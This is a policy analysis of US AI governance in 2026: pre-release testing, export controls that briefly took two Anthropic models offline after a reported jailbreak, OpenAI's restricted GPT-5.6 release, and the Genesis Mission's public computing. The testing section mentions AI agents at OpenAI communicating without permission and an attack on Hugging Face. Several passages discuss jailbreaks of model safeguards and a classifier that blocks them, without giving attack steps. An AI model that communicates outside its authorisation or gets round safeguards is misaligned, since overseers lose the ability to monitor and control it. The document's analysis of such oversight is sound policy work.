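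Testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones because a developer cannot withdraw published weights. But the process fits open-weight models badly, since the strongest ones come from Chinese labs, which have no reason to show them to the NSA first. If American developers of open models voluntarily wait a month and Chinese labs do not, users who want an open model will download a Chinese one sooner.

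In June David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy in the Trump White House, made a broader version of this complaint, warning that restricting access to America's best models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). His argument is stronger against lasting restrictions than against one-month restrictions, and when foreigners can already match the restricted models.

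### Whether 30 days is long enough

Thirty days is probably enough to get useful results on a model's cyber ability. Computers can run most of the tests automatically, thousands at a time, and it is easy to tell whether a model has broken into a simulated network. Staffing is a tighter limit than time. If the five companies with CAISI agreements each produced four major models a year, CAISI could spend at most $500,000 on each, even if it spent its whole budget on these reviews. At 30 days per review, it would be examining one or two models at any time.

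Testing models on biology takes longer. A good way to learn whether a model helps amateurs is to give some of them the model and others only the internet, then compare their work in a real laboratory, which takes months. Testers with a month have to rely on written questions and expert judgement, which are better at measuring what information a model can provide than what a beginner could do with the model.

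Loss of control is even harder to test for. At OpenAI, the first signs of agents communicating without permission appeared in late May, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. A 30-day test in June might have missed both, especially if it used different tasks and fewer agents. Users also keep discovering new abilities after a release, as they connect a model to better tools.

A longer wait would help with some of this, but starting earlier would delay releases less. The order already lets labs consult the government about models "under development". Testers could prepare on an unfinished version and use the last 30 days to check what had changed. They could also keep testing after release, as the 2024 agreements allowed, although finding a problem then is of little use if the weights are already public.

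### From voluntary to compulsory testing

Eight days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic proposed that Congress make independent safety testing compulsory. The rule would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). The government would be able to block or delay a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that a new aircraft be approved before it carries passengers. In an essay published with the proposal, Dario Amodei argued that AI advances very quickly while legislation moves very slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

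By the end of November Amodei wanted more, and his second essay on pacing the frontier proposes five elements for a federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in detail.

A company would first have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would then test the model. Evaluators would also work inside each lab with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. The fourth element would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. The last and vaguest element would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

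| | Executive Order 14409 | Anthropic's June proposal | Amodei's November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary, except for the NSA's assessment | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Risks | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, AI-accelerated AI research | Biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other national-security risks |
| What the government could stop | Nothing | Release | Release, and training or use inside the lab |

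The power over training and internal use is the most important change from June. It would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, because a lab could no longer avoid review by not releasing a dangerous model. It would also be much more intrusive for private companies than any review of finished products. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar power, but only for emergencies.

The speed limit, a wait before a lab can use a new model for research, could delay development more than the order's 30-day review before release, depending on how long the wait is. The review delays customers' access but doesn't affect the lab's own research. The wait slows work on the next model, so the delays could add up from one generation to the next. Amodei deliberately accepts this slowdown, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the limit for its own models.

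To keep China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei would combine the law with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation. Lifland thinks the plan is too weak. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research slowly.

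Before a government gets the power to block models, lawmakers should ask how it might abuse that power. The administration that would run Amodei's system in 2027 has declared his company a supply-chain risk. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Such a process would need published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court, and the existing framework offers none of these in public. It would also need capable testers. A $10 million office without a permanent head could not do the job, and licensed companies would need a reason not to go easy on the labs that hire them.

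### The charge of "regulatory capture"

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Economists usually use the term for a regulator that ends up serving the industry it supervises, but Sacks means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that suit the company. He had made the same charge in August, when he also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

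The charge has some merit, because compliance costs are a heavier burden for small challengers. A limit on how fast the whole industry advances would especially benefit whoever was ahead when it took effect, because the others would have less chance to overtake them.

Several parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-interest. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would normally ask for a single federal rule that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity if it complied. Amodei asks for neither. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal would also exempt nearly every start-up, though they would cover a rival spending heavily to catch up.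 OpenAI's June proposal fits Sacks's description better. The Institute for Security and Technology found that it described the override of state law in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, November 30. VandeHei and Allen take this as a sign that the labs do not trust themselves to control what they are building. Sacks can read it as three market leaders agreeing on rules for everyone else. Both readings could be true, and neither shows whether the rules are good. A rule that helps Anthropic may still prevent a disaster, and governments can limit the unfair advantage by changing the rule, for example by testing small companies' models for free or applying a pace limit only to the leaders.

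Compulsory testing has a better chance in the new Congress, since Democrats will control both chambers from January and have called AI a top priority. The president can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the president to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate.

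## The June 2026 export-control order on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models. President Trump had set up the voluntary review of new models ten days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on June 30.

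### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted defenders in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AISI and private firms, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says officials knew the release date and did not object.

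Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, also tested Fable 5. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way round some of the safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's models.

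The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks says that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

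Both accounts could be largely true, since officials can press a company for hours without showing it any evidence. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

### What worried the government

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. The source also complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness".

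Anthropic thought the findings were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could produce the same results. If so, a Chinese spy cut off by the order could still get what the reported jailbreak offered from another model. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

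A dispute over who could use Anthropic's strongest models explains why the order covered Mythos 5 better than the jailbreak does, since Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get round. Herrera and Nolan report that officials had approved a list of 111 more organisations for Glasswing, many of them overseas, before Anthropic told the government it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the expansion had already damaged trust. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

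Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. CAISI has stopped publishing its results, so outsiders cannot check how strong the evidence was.

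### How using a model became an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government can issue them without public consultation and, Kessler said, without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

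The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) define a deemed export as releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. If a company in Texas shows a controlled design to a French engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule exempts permanent residents and naturalised citizens, so a Chinese engineer with a green card could have used Fable 5 legally, while a British colleague on a work visa could not.

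Lutnick cited two legal powers, neither of which suited the order well. The first is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to cover foreigners of every nationality, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. If Anthropic had applied for a licence, it would probably have been refused, because applications under this regulation face a presumption of denial.

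The second power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The act's text on GovInfo applies those controls to technology that officials have identified through a process with a public comment period. On June 18, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process the act requires. They also asked about ten other questions, including what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the order.

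The hardest question is whether using a hosted model is an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user receives only answers. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to do so if the law already covered such access.

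The government could argue that access amounts to a transfer because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a patient engineer can work out the source code from the object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat with Fable 5 one either.

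Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyber weapons. This could justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking a Canadian who wants help with a spreadsheet, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate harmless answers from dangerous ones. The order was easiest to justify where it stopped foreign employees from handling the weights, which are the technology itself.

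Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating to extend access to Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners.

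In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI judged the old safeguards that strong, the case for an emergency order was weak, but only Anthropic has reported CAISI's view.

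Lutnick's withdrawal letter lists three promises by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offers officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

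Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. By Anthropic's tests, the June jailbreak would have scored very low on added ability. A shared scale could have helped both sides discuss the jailbreak's severity, which would have been more useful than arguing about whether Anthropic was serious.

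Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 companies on June 26.

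| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Legal order from the Commerce Department | Request from the White House |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Outside users allowed | None at first, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Threatened penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | None announced |
| Time until general release | 18 days offline, with Fable 5 back the next day | 13 days |

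The request had some technical basis. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while writing about a third as much text. OpenAI had shown the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. But it did not expect to need their approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It complied but argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

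After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. A White House official denied having cleared it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, but OpenAI had agreed to the limits while its main rival's two best models were offline under threat of prosecution, so it had good reason to treat the request as a requirement. Lutnick also made the denial harder to believe by writing publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

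### What the shutdown cost and achieved

Few customers can have depended on a model that was three days old, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The shutdown still inconvenienced companies whose software automatically switches to the newest version. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every tool that might call either model, including tools that foreign employees used indirectly. Defenders lost more, because Mythos 5 was their strongest tool for finding flaws. American organisations on the approved list waited two weeks to get it back, and some foreign ones waited longer.

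The order also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's newest models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warns that a control on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A lasting ban would make it much harder for American labs to hire from abroad.

Allied governments learned that Washington could cut off an American model overnight. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had barred suppliers from disabling AI that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic do much the same to America's allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that such episodes will increase interest in home-grown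 models and open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese.

On the benefit side, Anthropic blocked a known jailbreak and promised the government earlier access and faster warnings. It would probably have fixed the jailbreak anyway, though perhaps not as quickly. The order may have done more for security by changing how other labs behave. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary process. That gives labs a reason to cooperate, but also to tell officials only what they must, since reporting a weakness might lead to another order.

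### Eighteen days of a five-month lead

One way to judge the order is by its effect on the American lead. Mythos 5 was released 148 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that AISI found comparable. American defenders on the approved list went without Mythos 5 for 14 of those days (9%), and Fable's users went without Fable for 18 (12%).

The order probably did not hold back Chinese labs by a similar amount, which might have justified the harm. Anthropic already barred users in China, although labs there had got round such restrictions with fraudulent accounts. The shutdown stopped them distilling the new models for 18 days at most. It did not slow their own research, nor did the order better protect the weights, which a spy who wanted the full model would have tried to steal.

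Two weeks without the newest model probably did little harm to Anthropic's research either. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of a lab's researchers are foreign and that the newest model makes each researcher 20% more productive. Barring the foreign researchers from it would cut the lab's research output by 5%, a loss of less than a day's work over two weeks but about 18 days' work over a year. If Lutnick had kept the ban on foreign staff, it could therefore have damaged the lead far more than the brief shutdown did.

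### The case for a fast emergency power

An emergency power makes particular sense for closed models because their developers can withdraw them completely. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide less than five hours after receiving the letter. That speed is of little use if officials must first spend months writing a rule, since a jailbreak that unlocked all of a model's hacking skills could help criminals attack hospitals within hours.

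The developer should not make the final decision on whether a flaw is serious. It loses money when a model is offline, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it judged this jailbreak to be minor. The government may also have information it cannot share with the company, such as which foreign agency is trying to use the flaw. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic itself had proposed a power to block unsafe releases.

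Congress had not passed a law for this situation, so officials who believed the danger was real had to use existing laws. Their choice is easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent policy.

Even a good emergency power can do a lot of harm if officials use it for minor flaws. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If officials received 20 reports of such jailbreaks in a year and stopped a model for 18 days after each, the stoppages would total 360 days. Officials need a way to tell a minor bypass from one that unlocks most of a model's dangerous abilities before an emergency begins.

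### Published grounds and a right of appeal

A statute could set that threshold without slowing the government down. Officials could stop a model at once but would have to give the company their evidence in writing within a day. An independent laboratory could then test whether the flaw allows anything that other models don't, and a judge with access to secret evidence could hear an appeal within a week. The order would stay in force during the appeal but lapse unless officials renewed it.

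In June, this process would quickly have reached the main factual dispute. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that other models could do the same things, and a laboratory could probably have checked that over a weekend. If the check had shown that Anthropic was wrong, the government would have had a much stronger case for keeping Fable 5 offline.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would provide part of this, but only for an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous property damage. On the public evidence, the reported jailbreak would probably not have met that test. Some officials would see this as a flaw, because by the time a disaster is imminent, it may be too late to act. Congress could set a lower threshold for a pause of a few days and a higher one for longer pauses.

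Judges may still defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But labs can fix a problem before release only if they know what officials consider unacceptable. Publishing the grounds for an order would also make favouritism easier to detect. Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which gave critics a reason to suspect a grudge. If the government had applied a known standard to every lab, it could have answered those critics with test results.

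A new law could also target dangerous uses of a model, whatever the user's nationality. Export controls restrict foreigners, but a model that helps people break into hospital computer systems is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, that criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in Toronto lost access.

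## The Genesis Mission and publicly owned computing

When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, its customers had no copies to fall back on. A government can depend less on private companies by owning some of what AI needs. The US Department of Energy already owns 17 national laboratories, several of the world's fastest supercomputers, decades of scientific data and large sites with high-capacity power lines. It does not own a frontier model, so it still needs private labs to supply one.

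### One platform for the national laboratories

President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, to join these assets. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. That would take growth of about 7% a year, though there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity.

The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for an American Science and Security Platform that would connect the laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services, federal datasets, robotic laboratories and AI models for particular sciences. An AI agent could then propose a new alloy, test it in a simulation and have a robot make a sample, without a researcher having to apply to three institutions.

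The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computing and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. It had until August 21, 2026 (day 270) to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. A progress report was due to the president after a year, but the order does not require anyone to publish it.

The order provided no money. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced the first awards, worth over $320 million, that December. By July 2026 the White House counted $5 billion in federal commitments, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

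Companies quickly joined the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir. They signed memorandums of understanding, which usually state an intention to work together without committing anyone to pay. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that 11 partners made firmer commitments in October 2026, pledging $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic also contributed, about seven months after the president had told every agency to stop using its products.

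### What worked after a year

The department showed the platform at a summit in Washington on July 22, a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience after several delays. In the video, a researcher picks a frontier model from a menu, generates a key and starts work without going through procurement. Researchers can also log in through their own institutions, a feature officials had spent months on because they had to settle administrative as well as technical questions.

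A video can show that the platform's parts fit together, but not how it copes with hundreds of teams, which were only then about to get access. At the summit, the department announced 278 teams from 342 institutions. It had allocated $250 million, an average of about $900,000 per team. Most will get less, since one nuclear energy project led by Idaho National Laboratory is due $60 million over three years.

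By October the total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers had submitted more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, so fewer than 6% succeeded. The proposals show real demand for the Mission, but they also reflect researchers' general need for funding, and the projects are too recent to have produced much science. Some of the money may have come at the expense of other research, though Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the Mission, disputed reports of this when Zhang interviewed him in November.

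### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The national laboratories had private companies' AI models on their own computers before the Genesis Mission began. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes it as a shared resource for Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons.

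That May, OpenAI's representatives arrived with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of the company's newest models. Venado has no connection to the internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by late August Venado was also on a classified network, where scientists could use the model for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

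The arrangement has to protect each side's secrets, partly from the other. The escort and the closed machine protect OpenAI's weights from theft. The machine's lack of an outside connection also keeps weapons data from reaching OpenAI. The company still has some say in how the laboratories use the model. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety. On the military's isolated networks, Anthropic could see far less of what users were doing.

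When Venado moved to the classified network, a number of unclassified science projects lost access to it. Los Alamos planned two replacements, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science, and in April 2026 Vox expected both that summer. In July the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which runs the Energy Department's weapons programme, expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last only three to five years, so a delay of a year or more is a large part of a machine's useful life.

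The weapons programme also rents computing. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) opened a cloud service with Amazon Web Services for secret nuclear weapons data, the first approved for use across all its sites. The agency's first Genesis projects will run there. The Mission is therefore only loosely "publicly owned", since it includes private companies' models running on government machines and government data held on Amazon's cloud.

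The order requires strict vetting of university and company researchers, common rules on their access to data, and compliance with classification and export-control law. These conditions matter more once a single login opens many systems, because anyone who steals a researcher's account can reach whatever that researcher can. They could also slow down teams with foreign members, who are common in American science.

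### Private data centres on federal land

The department is also offering companies its land. In April 2025 it named 16 sites that might suit AI data centres, and it later chose four to go first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Portsmouth, in Ohio, was not one of the four but had a project by March 2026. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, which was one of the four, the department stopped accepting the proposals it had requested, Pounds reported in August in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

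| Site | Developer | Plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield for the data centre, NextEra for power | 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of computing, 2 GW of gas generation, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developers chosen by July 2026, completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW data centre, 2 GW of generation, with gas first and nuclear later | Lease negotiations announced in July 2026 |

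Paducah is a former uranium enrichment plant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion, 20 times the federal commitment to the whole Genesis Mission. Brookfield will run the data centre and NextEra will own the power plant. The announcement does not give the rent or the length of the lease, or name any lab that will use the computers. The lease at Savannah River would be phased, which normally means a developer takes over land in stages as it meets agreed conditions.

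The department says the Paducah project will produce more electricity than it uses and send the rest to the regional grid. With everything running at full power, 2 GW of generation leaves only 0.2 GW to spare, enough for about 150,000 homes by the rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). If repairs and maintenance held the gas plant to an average of 90% of its capacity, there would be no surplus when the computers ran at full power. Batteries can cover a short gap but do not generate electricity. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement, and it could ask who pays when the campus draws on the grid.

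There is a reasonable case for using this land, since Paducah already has power lines, water and fibre-optic cables, and few people want to live on a site whose cleanup is due to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. But officials also want to get past growing local opposition to data centres, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Federal ownership of the land does not address neighbours' objections to noise or water use.

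### Computing time for universities

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) serves academic researchers more directly. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profit organisations. A researcher proposes a project, and if reviewers accept it, the team gets time on a public supercomputer or credits with a cloud company. Several hundred teams have used it. Researchers can choose more of their own questions through NAIRR than through the Genesis Mission, which has a national list of challenges.

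In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years. The pilot instead relied heavily on existing budgets and donations, including $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. The proposed $2.6 billion would cover less than 3% of the cost of the Paducah project.

A small public machine can still support a lot of research that doesn't need frontier-scale computing. A university team studying how an open-weight model hides its reasoning might need 64 chips for a month. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $115,000, which many grants could not cover. A public machine with 2,560 chips could run 40 such projects at a time, or 480 in a year.

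### Public machines beside a frontier lab's

Venado, which opened in 2024, has 2,560 Nvidia superchips, each with one Hopper-generation AI processor. xAI's Colossus opened in Memphis the same year with 100,000 Hopper processors, about 39 times as many.

Venado is far from the largest public machine. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024. It has about 44,000 AMD processors and draws about 30 megawatts. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, which it expected to bring well over a gigawatt of computing online in 2026. One gigawatt, from a single lab's contract, would run more than 30 El Capitans. Electricity is a crude measure of computing power, and it probably understates the gap for training large models, because Google's chips are specialised for AI, whereas El Capitan was built for very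 precise physics simulations.

A rough calculation shows what the gap means in practice. The FRONTIER Act would start to apply to a company at 10²⁶ computing operations for one model. Vox gives Venado's speed as around 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is a theoretical peak. If a training run achieved a fifth of that, Venado would need

10²⁶ / (0.2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months with no other users. Colossus, as it first opened, would have needed about 15 days. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a government model that took 19 months to train could be worse than a free download by the time it was ready.

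Bigger public machines are coming. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It would give a public laboratory roughly as many processors as xAI had in 2024, and better ones. But scientists in many fields will want to use it, while a frontier lab can devote most of a machine to one model for months.

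### What the state gets from owning

Training a rival to Claude or ChatGPT is therefore a poor reason to build public computers at their present scale. A much better reason is to run a private company's model on secret data, such as weapons data, that no laboratory could send to an ordinary commercial service. Running a model also takes far less computing than training one. A copy on a government machine keeps working even if the supplier withdraws its public version or falls out with the president, although the government would still need the supplier for the next version.

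Owning the computers also means the state employs the specialists who run them and understand AI. They see what models can do with real scientific problems, and some know enough about nuclear physics or dangerous germs to judge whether a model's answers are a threat. CAISI can't hire many such people on its small budget. Los Alamos had already worked with OpenAI to assess the company's models. Still, the laboratories are following the companies, and Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

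The strongest objection is that publicly owned computing still depends on the companies from which the state wants independence. Venado, Mission and Vision all use Nvidia chips in machines from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and Nvidia has made the largest pledge to the Genesis Mission. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, was surprised by "how fast people became dependent" on OpenAI's model. The department has tried to limit its dependence. It wants products that run on any maker's chips, El Capitan uses AMD's, and the platform offers a choice of models, which makes switching easier. These steps protect the department if one supplier becomes difficult, but not if a shortage affects all of them.

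Credits are a weaker form of support than publicly owned computers. Once researchers have used up $200 million in OpenAI credits, the government owns no more computing than before, and many of those researchers will have built their work around OpenAI's models. Civilian agencies that accepted a chatbot for a dollar face the same problem.

The companies may also gain a lot from public data. Wilkinson notes that the first 278 awards included more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profits, and that large teams had to have a private partner. A company that helps to analyse decades of government experiments could learn things that improve its own products. This may still be a fair bargain, since the public also benefits from a better battery or a cheaper reactor, but that depends on whether the company can keep the data or train its commercial models on it. The order tells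 the department to write policies on intellectual property and agreements on the use of data and models, and these will determine what companies can do with the data.

The government seems not to have used all the bargaining power its land gives it. The department's announcement does not mention a public share of the Paducah campus's capacity. A 2% share, taken as part of the rent, would have given public researchers 36 megawatts of computing, more than El Capitan draws. Brookfield would have wanted something in return, because 2% of a $100 billion project is worth about $2 billion.

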